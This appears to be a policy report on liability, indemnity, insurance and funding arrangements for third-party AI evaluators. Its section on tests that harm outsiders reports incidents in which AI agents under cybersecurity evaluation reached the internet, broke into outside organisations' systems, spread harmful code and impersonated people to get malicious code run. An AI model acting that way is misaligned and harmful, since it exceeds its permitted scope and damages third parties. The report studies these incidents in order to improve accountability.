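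Charnock and colleagues expect such terms to make evaluators less likely to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions out of legal fear. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how evaluators behave with and without protection. They think the main difficulty is setting a boundary that protects legitimate testing without excusing conduct outside the agreed terms. That boundary matters most when an evaluator wants to investigate an unexpected finding. The work is then becoming most useful, but the agreed scope may not cover it, which leaves the legal protection uncertain. The paper recommends a process for requesting further access during an assessment, and the same process could extend the protection.

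Their discussion of legal protections doesn't mention indemnity, liability caps or insurance. With only a safe harbor, the evaluator would still face the hospital's claim alone.

### When a test harms outsiders

This kind of claim became a practical concern in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet through a test environment belonging to the security firm Irregular and broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a Claude model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers, which gave it access to a security company it had not identified beforehand. A tester therefore can't tell from a list of targets who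 might sue.

In the Irregular accident that OpenAI reported in August, the exercise's made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. Irregular also ran the environment in which a Meta model reached another company's systems, according to *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (Robinson, 2026). Irregular had raised $80 million the year before and might survive a claim that would close a small non-profit.

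Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular about whether the machines had internet access. It said both sides could have prevented them by checking the connections beforehand and reading the logs more closely. Anthropic is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that commitment doesn't establish who compensates the three organisations.

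The accident could be described as harm caused by the developer's model or as a fault in the evaluator's test environment, so the contract's wording could decide who bears the loss. An indemnity for harm caused by the model would put the loss on Anthropic, but if the indemnity excluded faults in the test environment, the loss would fall on Irregular. Robinson notes that public reporting doesn't disclose the contract terms or how the parties divided responsibility.

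The UK AI Security Institute's incident would be a different kind of case, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by an OpenAI model. The agents had been told which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. In the most serious episode, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade real software maintainers to run malicious code. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that such conduct could lead to claims for misrepresentation or for breaching the platform's terms.

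#### How an injured organisation might sue

US lawyers have looked first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. They compare this with the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had spread without further direction from him.

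The comparison fits some tests better than others. The provision requires intentional access as well as reckless damage, and an evaluator who knowingly gives a hacking agent an internet connection comes closer to intentional access than one who believed the environment was sealed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. Under an executive order of June 2026, the Attorney General must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so prosecutors may bring the question to court before any injured company does. An indemnity can't prevent a criminal case, though it can pay for the evaluator's lawyers.

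If a simple misconfiguration caused the harm, the injured organisation would more naturally claim negligence, arguing that the evaluator failed to take reasonable care. Robinson lists isolated networks, restricted credentials and continuous monitoring among the relevant precautions, but says they don't yet amount to a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. An evaluator therefore can't be sure in advance how much care is enough.

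Developers and evaluators are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the model. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and cannot itself be liable. According to ImmuniWeb's *Irregular won't reveal if more AI labs were hit by same evaluation*, a California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. That law does not settle whether the evaluator or the developer should be held responsible first.

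English courts might go further and make even careful evaluators pay for damage. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) found no case about an unintentional intrusion of this kind, but suggests that judges could borrow from the old rule about things "likely to do mischief if it escapes". Under that rule, which began with a burst reservoir, whoever kept the dangerous thing pays for the damage even if they took reasonable care. This is speculative, but it strengthens the case for evaluators to have indemnity or insurance.

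### Leaks and stolen access

If an evaluator leaks the developer's secrets, the most likely claimant is the developer itself, so an indemnity against outsiders' claims wouldn't help. The evaluator needs a promise not to sue or a limit on its liability. The limit has to cover breaches of confidentiality, which many commercial contracts leave uncapped.

One of METR's two security incidents gives an idea of the possible losses. Attackers stole a key in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which the developer had given METR for free (METR 2026). The key was on a researcher's own cloud server, where a flaw in an AI-written app had switched off the login check. A developer's lawyer might call that gross negligence. METR's lawyer could answer that the researcher had no access to sensitive data and had set up a login, which failed.

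In May, while attackers were probing METR's public systems, a separate bug made some unpublished test data accessible. The dataset accidentally included sensitive model output. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. If they had, the financial damage would have been hard to estimate, because it is unclear how much a rival would gain from a few leaked transcripts. This uncertainty makes a fixed cap on liability valuable to the evaluator.

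METR tries to limit such losses in advance by siloing its most restricted information so that fewer people can leak it, though this also means fewer colleagues can check the work. Researchers working on a non-public model refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

### Claims over the report itself

A developer that dislikes a report might sue for breach of confidentiality or for defamation. A promise not to sue addresses this risk at no cost to the developer, which can keep its right to sue over deliberate falsehoods or the release of real secrets. The promise has to cover publication as well as testing, or the developer could still sue the evaluator for describing a problem it found. The protection that Charnock and colleagues propose includes reporting through the agreed process.

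A favourable report carries a different risk. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards work, an insurer lowers the developer's premium, and criminals get past the safeguards a month later. The insurer, a corporate customer or an investor may then claim to have relied on a careless report.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by telling people not to rely on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* from NIST, a US government standards agency, goes further and forbids developers to imply that the government endorses the models NIST tests. But Brundage and colleagues want audits that users, investors and insurers can rely on, and the better evaluators meet that demand,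 the more people will have grounds to sue them.

### Orders to hand over documents

An evaluator can face legal costs even when no one brings a claim against it. If an injured company sues the developer, the company's lawyers may demand the evaluator's transcripts, notes and messages. The evaluator then has to find them, remove protected material and perhaps argue in court about what it can withhold. An indemnity that covers only "claims against the evaluator" may not cover these costs.

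Charnock and colleagues note that incident reports and board minutes may become open to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them, which gives developers a reason to share less. They propose that an evaluator who receives a legal demand for such material notify the developer where the law allows, and seek court orders that keep sensitive material confidential. If the developer wants the evaluator to resist the demand, it makes sense for the contract to require the developer to pay the evaluator's legal fees.

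A contract's deletion rules can also conflict with a legal duty to preserve evidence. Developers often want evaluators to destroy confidential material soon after a test, but Robinson warns that once someone can reasonably expect a lawsuit, the parties may have to preserve relevant logs. Under the US federal rules, courts can impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent. An evaluator that deleted files on schedule would probably avoid those penalties, but might still have to prove why it deleted them. NIST's agreement handles this conflict sensibly by requiring deletion of the developer's proprietary material within 60 days of the project's end, while letting NIST keep one secure copy as evidence that it followed the rules.

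### What is known about real contracts

Very little is public about how evaluation contracts divide losses. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for the Frontier Risk Report, but did not disclose their terms.

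Evaluators have disclosed more about publication rights than about liability. The four companies in METR's report had no right to approve it, although they could withhold their own non-public information or withdraw without public notice. When Redwood Research and METR later conducted an investigation at OpenAI, they could describe the general scope and terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. These terms help readers judge the reports, but they don't show who would have paid for an accident.

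NIST's ARIA agreement is one of the few evaluation contracts with a published liability clause. Neither NIST nor the developer indemnifies the other. Claims over the actions of NIST employees fall under federal law, including the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for some kinds of negligence. The clause also cites the Anti-Deficiency Act, which makes an open-ended indemnity from NIST very difficult because it stops agencies from promising money that Congress hasn't provided. The developer gives no warranty that its software doesn't infringe other people's patents.

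This agreement is a poor guide to the terms a private evaluator could negotiate for a dangerous test. NIST has the legal position of a government agency, and the ARIA pilot tested chatbots on TV spoilers, meal planning and finding routes. A private firm that sends hacking agents into a simulated bank faces more risk and has no statute to protect it.

### What each arrangement would leave the evaluator to pay

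A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A cybersecurity test spreads beyond its test environment and causes $3 million of damage to an outside company, which sues the evaluator and wins the full amount. The evaluator's legal costs are another $400,000. The developer had paid the evaluator a $500,000 fee. Any insurance covers both damages and legal costs, has no deductible, and pays in addition to the indemnity.

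| Protection | Others pay | Evaluator pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.4 million |
| Indemnity capped at the fee | $500,000 | $2.9 million |
| Same indemnity plus $1 million of insurance | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Uncapped indemnity excluding gross negligence: ordinary carelessness | $3.4 million | $0 |
| Uncapped indemnity excluding gross negligence: gross negligence | $0 | $3.4 million |

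Capping an indemnity at the fee is a common negotiating position. Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI Output* advises AI start-ups to tie the indemnities they give customers to the fees paid under the contract. Such a cap is reasonable for the company giving the indemnity, but the damage from a test has no particular relation to its price. The capped indemnity here covers about 15% of the loss, or 44% when combined with the insurance. Under the decision rule at the start of the report, an indemnity had to cover more than three-quarters of the loss to change the evaluator's choice on its own. A cap equal to the fee would give METR no cover, because it takes no money from AI companies.

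It would be better to base the liability cap on the possible harm. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by lawyers at ArentFox Schiff, reports that contracts for medical AI are moving towards this, with higher caps for tools that support clinical decisions than for administrative software. Some contracts also require the parties to review the indemnity if the AI system changes substantially. An evaluation contract could likewise set a low cap for a questionnaire and a much higher one for a hacking test with internet access, and require a review when a more capable model arrives.

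The uncapped indemnity covers all of the evaluator's loss, or none of it if a court finds gross negligence, meaning a serious disregard of obvious risks. If the chance of that finding were 20%, the evaluator's expected share would be $680,000, compared with a certain $1.9 million under the capped indemnity with insurance. The uncapped indemnity has the lower expected cost until the chance reaches about 56%. A non-profit with $1.5 million in the bank has even more reason to prefer the uncapped indemnity, because the capped one with insurance would certainly bankrupt it, while the uncapped one would leave it an 80% chance of owing nothing.

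The evaluator must pay its lawyers the $400,000 long before a court decides how careless it was. If the developer reimburses these costs only after judgment, a small evaluator may have to settle a case it could have won. The contract can instead require the developer to pay legal costs as they arise and let it recover them later if the court finds the evaluator grossly negligent.

The company could also sue the developer, which usually has more money. Suppose the developer pays the same $3.4 million in damages and legal costs, then tries to recover it from the evaluator. If the contract limits the evaluator's liability to $500,000, the evaluator would owe that amount and the developer would bear the remaining $2.9 million, the reverse of their shares under the capped indemnity. If the evaluator negotiates only one of these terms, its protection depends on whom the injured company sues.

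#### Exclusions and realistic tests

A loosely written exclusion for gross negligence could remove protection from some of the most informative tests. Cohen and colleagues base their argument for recklessness on disabled safeguards and a connection to outside networks, but the UK AI Security Institute used both on purpose. With such an exclusion, a developer could approve the same set-up before a test and call it gross negligence afterwards.

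The parties can prevent this by writing down the risks they have agreed to take. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved them, and say that this can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. If the contract also states that using an approved configuration isn't in itself gross negligence, the exclusion applies only to how carefully the evaluator carried out the plan.

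### Would full indemnity make evaluators careless?

The standard objection to a full indemnity is that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Suppose an evaluator could spend $60,000 checking every connection out of its test environment, and that this would cut the chance of the $3.4 million accident from 4% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $102,000 (these numbers are also invented). An evaluator that bears the whole loss has good reason to do the check, but one with a full indemnity would be spending its own $60,000 to reduce the developer's losses.

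METR's March incident gives the objection some support. METR says it failed to notice the theft of credits sooner partly because it wasn't paying for them, which left no natural ceiling on spending. But it also cites ordinary noise from its large-scale tests and gaps in its internal dashboard. Afterwards it hired a security lead and improved its monitoring, even though the credits had cost it nothing. Evaluators also have a reputation to protect. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on the attention Irregular received after the summer's accidents, which an indemnity wouldn't have prevented.

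An unprotected evaluator may not take much care either. A non-profit with $500,000 can't lose more than that, however much damage it does, so the check saves it only 3% of $500,000, or $15,000, and costs four times as much. The injured company would also recover little of its loss. With this danger in mind, Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors that avoids "a liability gap" and depends on the auditor following established good practice.

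The contract can make the indemnity conditional on the $60,000 check, and the developer can pay for it. This works better than a deductible, which leaves the first part of any loss with the evaluator. A deductible would have to be at least $2 million to make the check worthwhile for the evaluator, enough to ruin most small evaluators. Under the indemnity, the developer bears the loss, so spending $60,000 on the check saves it $102,000 on average. The indemnity therefore gives the developer the reason to take care that the evaluator has lost, provided the developer can see what the evaluator is doing. Anthropic has already said that it will do more rigorous assurance work with its vendors.

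This supervision leads to the other objection, that indemnity gives the developer leverage. A company that inspects the evaluator's methods for safety can influence them for other reasons. ArentFox Schiff notes that AI indemnity clauses increasingly specify who controls the defence in a lawsuit. If the developer does, it may choose the lawyers and agree to a settlement that blames the evaluator. It can also dispute whether the indemnity applies, and an evaluator waiting for a $3.4 million payment has a strong reason not to publish something that will annoy the developer.

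Better drafting removes some of this leverage. The contract can define the exclusions narrowly, keep the indemnity in force after the engagement ends, and specify that no finding or publication affects it. An independent arbitrator can decide disputes about coverage. The evaluator can also insist on its own lawyer whenever its interests and the developer's diverge.

Insurance does more for independence, because the insurer has no particular interest in whether the developer likes the report. But it may charge more for realistic tests or refuse to cover them, and it will probably want proof of good controls. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether records alone would show an agent's instructions, its credentials and the outside systems it contacted, and expects insurers to ask similar questions. Cover may be hard to find at any price. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide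 quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, which suggests that an evaluator shouldn't assume an ordinary business policy will pay.

### How financial auditors and carbon verifiers are treated

Financial auditors have argued over these questions for about a century, mostly in disputes with people who relied on a favourable report. In 1931 New York's highest court held in *Ultramares v. Touche* that a careless auditor was not liable to every lender who might read the accounts, though it could be liable for fraud. The House of Lords took a similarly narrow view of auditors' duties to investors in *Caparo v. Dickman* in 1990. But the US Securities Act of 1933 makes auditors liable to investors for false audited accounts in the documents for a public share offering, unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation.

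The law also restricts how much liability auditors can pass on to their clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that an auditor isn't independent if a client indemnifies it against the auditor's own negligence, because the indemnity weakens an important incentive to be objective. The UK's Companies Act 2006 generally forbids a company to indemnify its auditor for negligence in the audit, but lets them agree to limit the auditor's liability if shareholders approve and the limit is fair and reasonable. German statute caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence.

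Restrictions on indemnifying financial auditors are a serious precedent against full indemnity for AI evaluators, but the precedent is relevant to only some of their risks. A financial auditor reads records and interviews staff, whereas an AI evaluator may run an agent that could break into a third party's computer. Indemnity for accidents during a test gives the evaluator no added reason to write a favourable report. But if the developer promises to pay anyone who loses money by relying on a favourable report, the evaluator can approve a bad model without having to pay for the resulting losses. A contract can therefore indemnify the evaluator for accidents while leaving it and its insurer responsible for careless conclusions.

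Carbon market rules are based on the assumption that a verifier should be able to pay if it is held liable. UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 accreditation*, in force since October 2025, sets the rules for firms that check emission cuts under a UN carbon market created by the Paris Agreement. A verifier must be a legal entity that can be sued in its own name. It must keep a record of legal proceedings that could damage its standing, and file a report even when there are none. At least once a year it must analyse the risks of its work and show that it has liability insurance, financial reserves or both, and the rules don't list an indemnity from the client as an alternative.

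The UN standard's examples of risk mostly concern harm to the client, such as a wrong figure for emission cuts or a late report. AI evaluators would also need to consider harm to outsiders. The standard leaves the amount of cover to a risk calculation, and one method it suggests is to multiply the impact of a problem by its frequency. For an evaluator with a 2% yearly chance of the $3.4 million accident, this gives $68,000, about a sixth of the lawyers' bill. Reserves of that size would help with small, regular mistakes. For a rare and expensive accident, the evaluator would need an insurer that can spread the loss over many policyholders, or a developer rich enough to bear it.

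## What evaluation costs and who pays for it now

Most evaluations end without an accident or a lawsuit, but all of them require staff time, computing and security spending. A small evaluator has to pay these costs every month, even if a developer has agreed to cover its legal risks.

### Specialist staff

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have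 been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

That is 27.5 person-weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's time, for a rough answer to one question about one company. If that person costs $400,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), the labour costs about $212,000. At $1 million a year, it costs about $529,000.

The higher figure matters because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* quotes a 2023 comment in which Anthropic told a US government agency that people with red-teaming skills worked mostly inside private AI labs. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially given "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

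### Computing

Simple tests can be cheap. In 2025 the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Costs rise when evaluators give a model days of work instead of minutes, repeat each task to see how much the results vary, or try many ways to draw out a hidden ability.

METR gets its tokens (the units of text developers use to measure model usage) for free, so its accounts don't show what its tests would cost another evaluator. Those tests were large enough to help hide the theft of credits in March 2026, which suggests the cost would be high. A non-profit that had to pay list prices would probably test less.

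### Human participants and experts

Some questions about AI can't be answered without human participants. In 2025 METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do software tasks with and without AI tools. The study covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, so the developers' pay alone would have come to roughly $74,000. A follow-up study had grown to about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by November 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

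These costs rise as models improve. METR's time-horizon estimates depend on timing people, and most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. Frontier models could already complete many of them by late 2025, so METR began building longer ones. At $150 an hour, paying one person to attempt an eight-hour task costs $1,200, and a 40-hour task costs $6,000. Three attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would cost $360,000, and some of those people would give up or fail. A shortage of long tasks is one likely reason METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol had very wide confidence intervals.

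METR has partly moved to other kinds of evidence. Its Frontier Risk Report used six benchmarks, two of them from outside METR, and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure (METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). An open-ended challenge doesn't need dozens of paid human attempts, but an expert has to read what the agent did and judge it.

Experts are scarcer in biology. *SecureBio*, a profile of the biosecurity organisation of that name, describes long virology tasks that the organisation developed for Anthropic with the consulting firm Deloitte and the scientific contractor Signature Science. The tasks test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Only someone who knows a good deal of virology can write such a task or judge whether the model's plan would work.

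### Security, legal work and the developer's own time

An evaluator pays for much of its security and legal work before it runs any tests. METR's spending on its security lead and its outside lawyers, Neal & Leroy, is an example. An organisation that does one sensitive evaluation a year needs nearly the same protections as one that does ten, so these costs are hardest for small groups and newcomers to bear.

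Shared tools can lower some of the fixed costs. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it, so METR's donors have in effect paid for part of other evaluators' work.

Developers have costs as well. Anthropic once said that an early collaboration with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its staff. This support never appears in an evaluator's budget, but it affects how often a developer will agree to a deep evaluation.

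Funding for a whole organisation runs into the millions. In late 2025 METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) could use about $5 million well in 2026, or about $15 million in total. That figure comes from a fundraising appeal, so it may differ from what METR actually spends. Among governments, the UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI in 2023, and the US Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

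### Four ways of paying

| Arrangement | Who pays | Limits on payment | Where the pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers give free usage | No money from AI companies | A small circle of donors; developers who could withdraw free usage |
| Contracted evaluators, such as OpenAI's testers | The developer, in cash or credits | OpenAI never ties pay to results | The hope of another contract |
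| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic; Accenture also invests | Anthropic would prefer other funders | Accenture's other business with Anthropic |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | No reliance on developers' fees | Ministers' priorities; need for developers' cooperation |

#### METR's donations and free usage

Donations allow METR to refuse payment from developers. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from loss of control.

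METR also cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Before this restriction, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Free usage is harder to refuse. METR uses developers' tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could therefore take away something METR's staff rely on every day, even if it had never paid METR. Barnes listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as organizations that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate."

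METR has several developers as suppliers, which protects its research because staff can switch to another company's model. This protects an evaluation of Claude much less, since only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic has also given six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

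METR could pay for the tokens it now gets free, but it would then need much more money from donors. For a test whose main expense is computing, relying on donors instead might make METR less independent overall. Free tokens also give an AI company less influence over an evaluator than the same value in cash, because they can't be used to pay salaries.

#### Fees and credits from OpenAI

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. Some assessors decline because of their views on accepting it. OpenAI says it offers compensation because outside testing needs stable funding to last, and it promises that no payment depends on the results.

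That promise rules out the crudest way of buying a good report. It doesn't cover the choice of whom to hire next time, and a fee makes that choice matter more. In the decision rule at the start of the report, the evaluator without any legal protection gained $300,000 from rigorous work and faced $450,000 in costs and risks. Suppose a developer adds a $200,000 fee for the extra work. The gain rises to $500,000, and the evaluator should go ahead. But if further paid contracts also raise the value of later work from $1 million to $2 million, a 10% chance of losing it now costs $200,000 instead of $100,000. The right side rises to $550,000, and the evaluator is back to preferring a light test. (All these figures are invented.)

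Unlike cash, credits pay only for the computing used to test OpenAI's models. Computing may be the smaller part of the cost, and the evaluator still has to find money for experts, security and lawyers.

The same pressure applies to private firms that depend on selling evaluations. Irregular, the security firm behind several of the summer's accidents, has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It can't easily replace a lost client, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The $80 million it raised from investors would help it survive the loss, but investors also expect it to grow, and so far its obvious customers are the companies whose models it tests. Apollo Research also charges fees. It refuses payment tied to the outcome, but that policy has the same limits as OpenAI's promise.

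#### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test a recent model for dangerous capabilities before release. The question defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company.

xAI answered no. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered yes, but said it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name, so outsiders cannot check its answer. OpenAI also answered yes and named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It said it had paid "private consultants" in some cases, without making payment conditional on what they found.

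OpenAI's answer fits the survey's definition only if a fee for testing doesn't count as a financial tie. Read strictly, the definition would exclude most contracted evaluators but still include METR, despite its free tokens. "Independent testing" in a system card can therefore describe quite different relationships, so readers need to know who paid and how.

The survey also asked how much evaluators could use the models. Zhipu AI reported no limits. OpenAI set higher limits for testers than for ordinary customers and said the rate could depend on what was technically feasible. Such limits may only reflect a shortage of chips, but when usage is free, they restrict how many times an evaluator can repeat a test, as a budget otherwise would.

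#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments (checks on whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) and tests of safeguards.

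If both companies spend evenly, that is $400 million a year, about 27 times what METR sought for its three main lines of work in 2026. The money is an expected investment in capacity rather than a fee for testing Claude, and some of it may go to training, software or work for other clients. Even so, no donor-funded evaluator operates at close to this scale.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the announcement of this arrangement also says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist for this purpose.

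A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so losing Anthropic's evaluation money would barely affect its finances. In that narrow sense, it is more independent than a small non-profit with the same contract would be.

The stronger pressure comes from Accenture's other business. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 the companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and Anthropic said the two would co-invest in a centre inside Accenture to design AI products for clients. If Faculty's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they could damage projects their colleagues were selling. Accenture can keep the evaluators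 apart from the sales staff, but the same senior management is responsible for both.

Accenture's wider business has some value for the evaluation. Anthropic says Accenture will bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI, and an evaluator with thousands of corporate users may notice failures that a small research group would miss. Accenture's clients would also have good reason to be angry if it passed a model that later harmed them.

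#### Government institutes

A publicly funded institute does not depend on winning its next contract, and it can run expensive tests that no customer has ordered. But ministers and legislators set its budget and can change what it looks for. In February 2025 the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute got a new name and mission a few months later, after a change of administration. These changes show that a tester with secure funding can still lose a whole area of inquiry, though they do not show that officials altered any finding.

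UK AISI also gives money to METR, so METR's independence from companies depends partly on a government that wants good relations with those companies. This pressure seems fairly mild as long as UK AISI is one of many donors.

### Criticism of donors and staff ties

METR and several of its peers rely on charitable funding, and critics have begun to ask where that money comes from. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the links that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators, have to AI companies and to charities in the effective altruism movement. In his view, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

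Bak-Coleman's main career example is Page Hedley, chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked at a Georgetown University research centre and at Longview Philanthropy, both of which Bak-Coleman ties to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman also cites Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was a founding advisor at Transluce. Bak-Coleman allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

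Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of its staff's conflicts. He thinks people would, and asks how they would feel about an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

METR lists Schmidt Sciences among its supporters, along with donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main source of money, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR's published ban on donations covers employees of frontier AI companies but doesn't mention the companies' investors.

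*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a related complaint about Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that these ties had directly influenced grants, but says no mechanism exists to prevent that. METR's partial list of supporters doesn't name Coefficient Giving.

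Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the companies. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see an evaluator as independent. METR had already said that it tries to avoid conflicts of interest, discloses those it can't remove, and depends on independent funding to choose its own research. This partly meets the test in METR's policy, if the disclosures are full enough for an outsider to apply that test.

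The ties create different incentives, which makes their effect on a report hard to predict. An investor might like to hear that Anthropic's models are safe, while a donor who has spent years worrying about human extinction may be more interested in evidence that they aren't. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but doesn't compare the findings of evaluators with and without them, so his case is stronger on public trust than on bias.

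To support his comparison with other industries, he links to a Cochrane review, which found that medical studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. This is good evidence about what happens when a company pays for research on its own product, so it is more relevant to OpenAI's fees and Anthropic's contract with Accenture than to a foundation whose founder owns shares.

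Apart from the question of money, METR has disclosed personal ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also says METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, who divide their time among several developers and METR's own research.

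It would be hard to fix both problems at once. Tom Cunningham, METR's new senior economist in late 2025, had most recently worked as a data scientist at OpenAI. Someone with that background knows what to ask for and when an answer is incomplete. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a developer or had close friends there would have to train more of its own people, at salaries the developers could easily beat.

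## Ways to pay evaluators without buying the result

OpenAI and Apollo Research both refuse to make payment depend on what a test finds. But a developer still chooses who tests its next model and can use that choice to reward leniency.

### Why auditors go easy on clients who choose them

Suppose two honest evaluators charge the same flat fee, but one is a little quicker to dismiss an odd result as noise. A developer that has tried both will probably find the lenient one easier to work with and hire it again. After a few rounds, the lenient evaluator has most of the work and the money to train new staff, even though neither evaluator has changed a report for money. Other evaluators who notice who gets hired then have a reason to become more lenient too.

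Price competition also encourages lenient audits. A client that only wants a certificate will look for a cheap one, and an auditor can charge less by skipping some of the tests. Selling the client other services gives the auditor another reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

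Auditors also have reasons to be strict, since people who rely on a report value it more when it comes from a firm known for accuracy. It is usually hard to tell which pressure is stronger, because readers of a favourable report can't check whether it is true. A field experiment in India made that check possible.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

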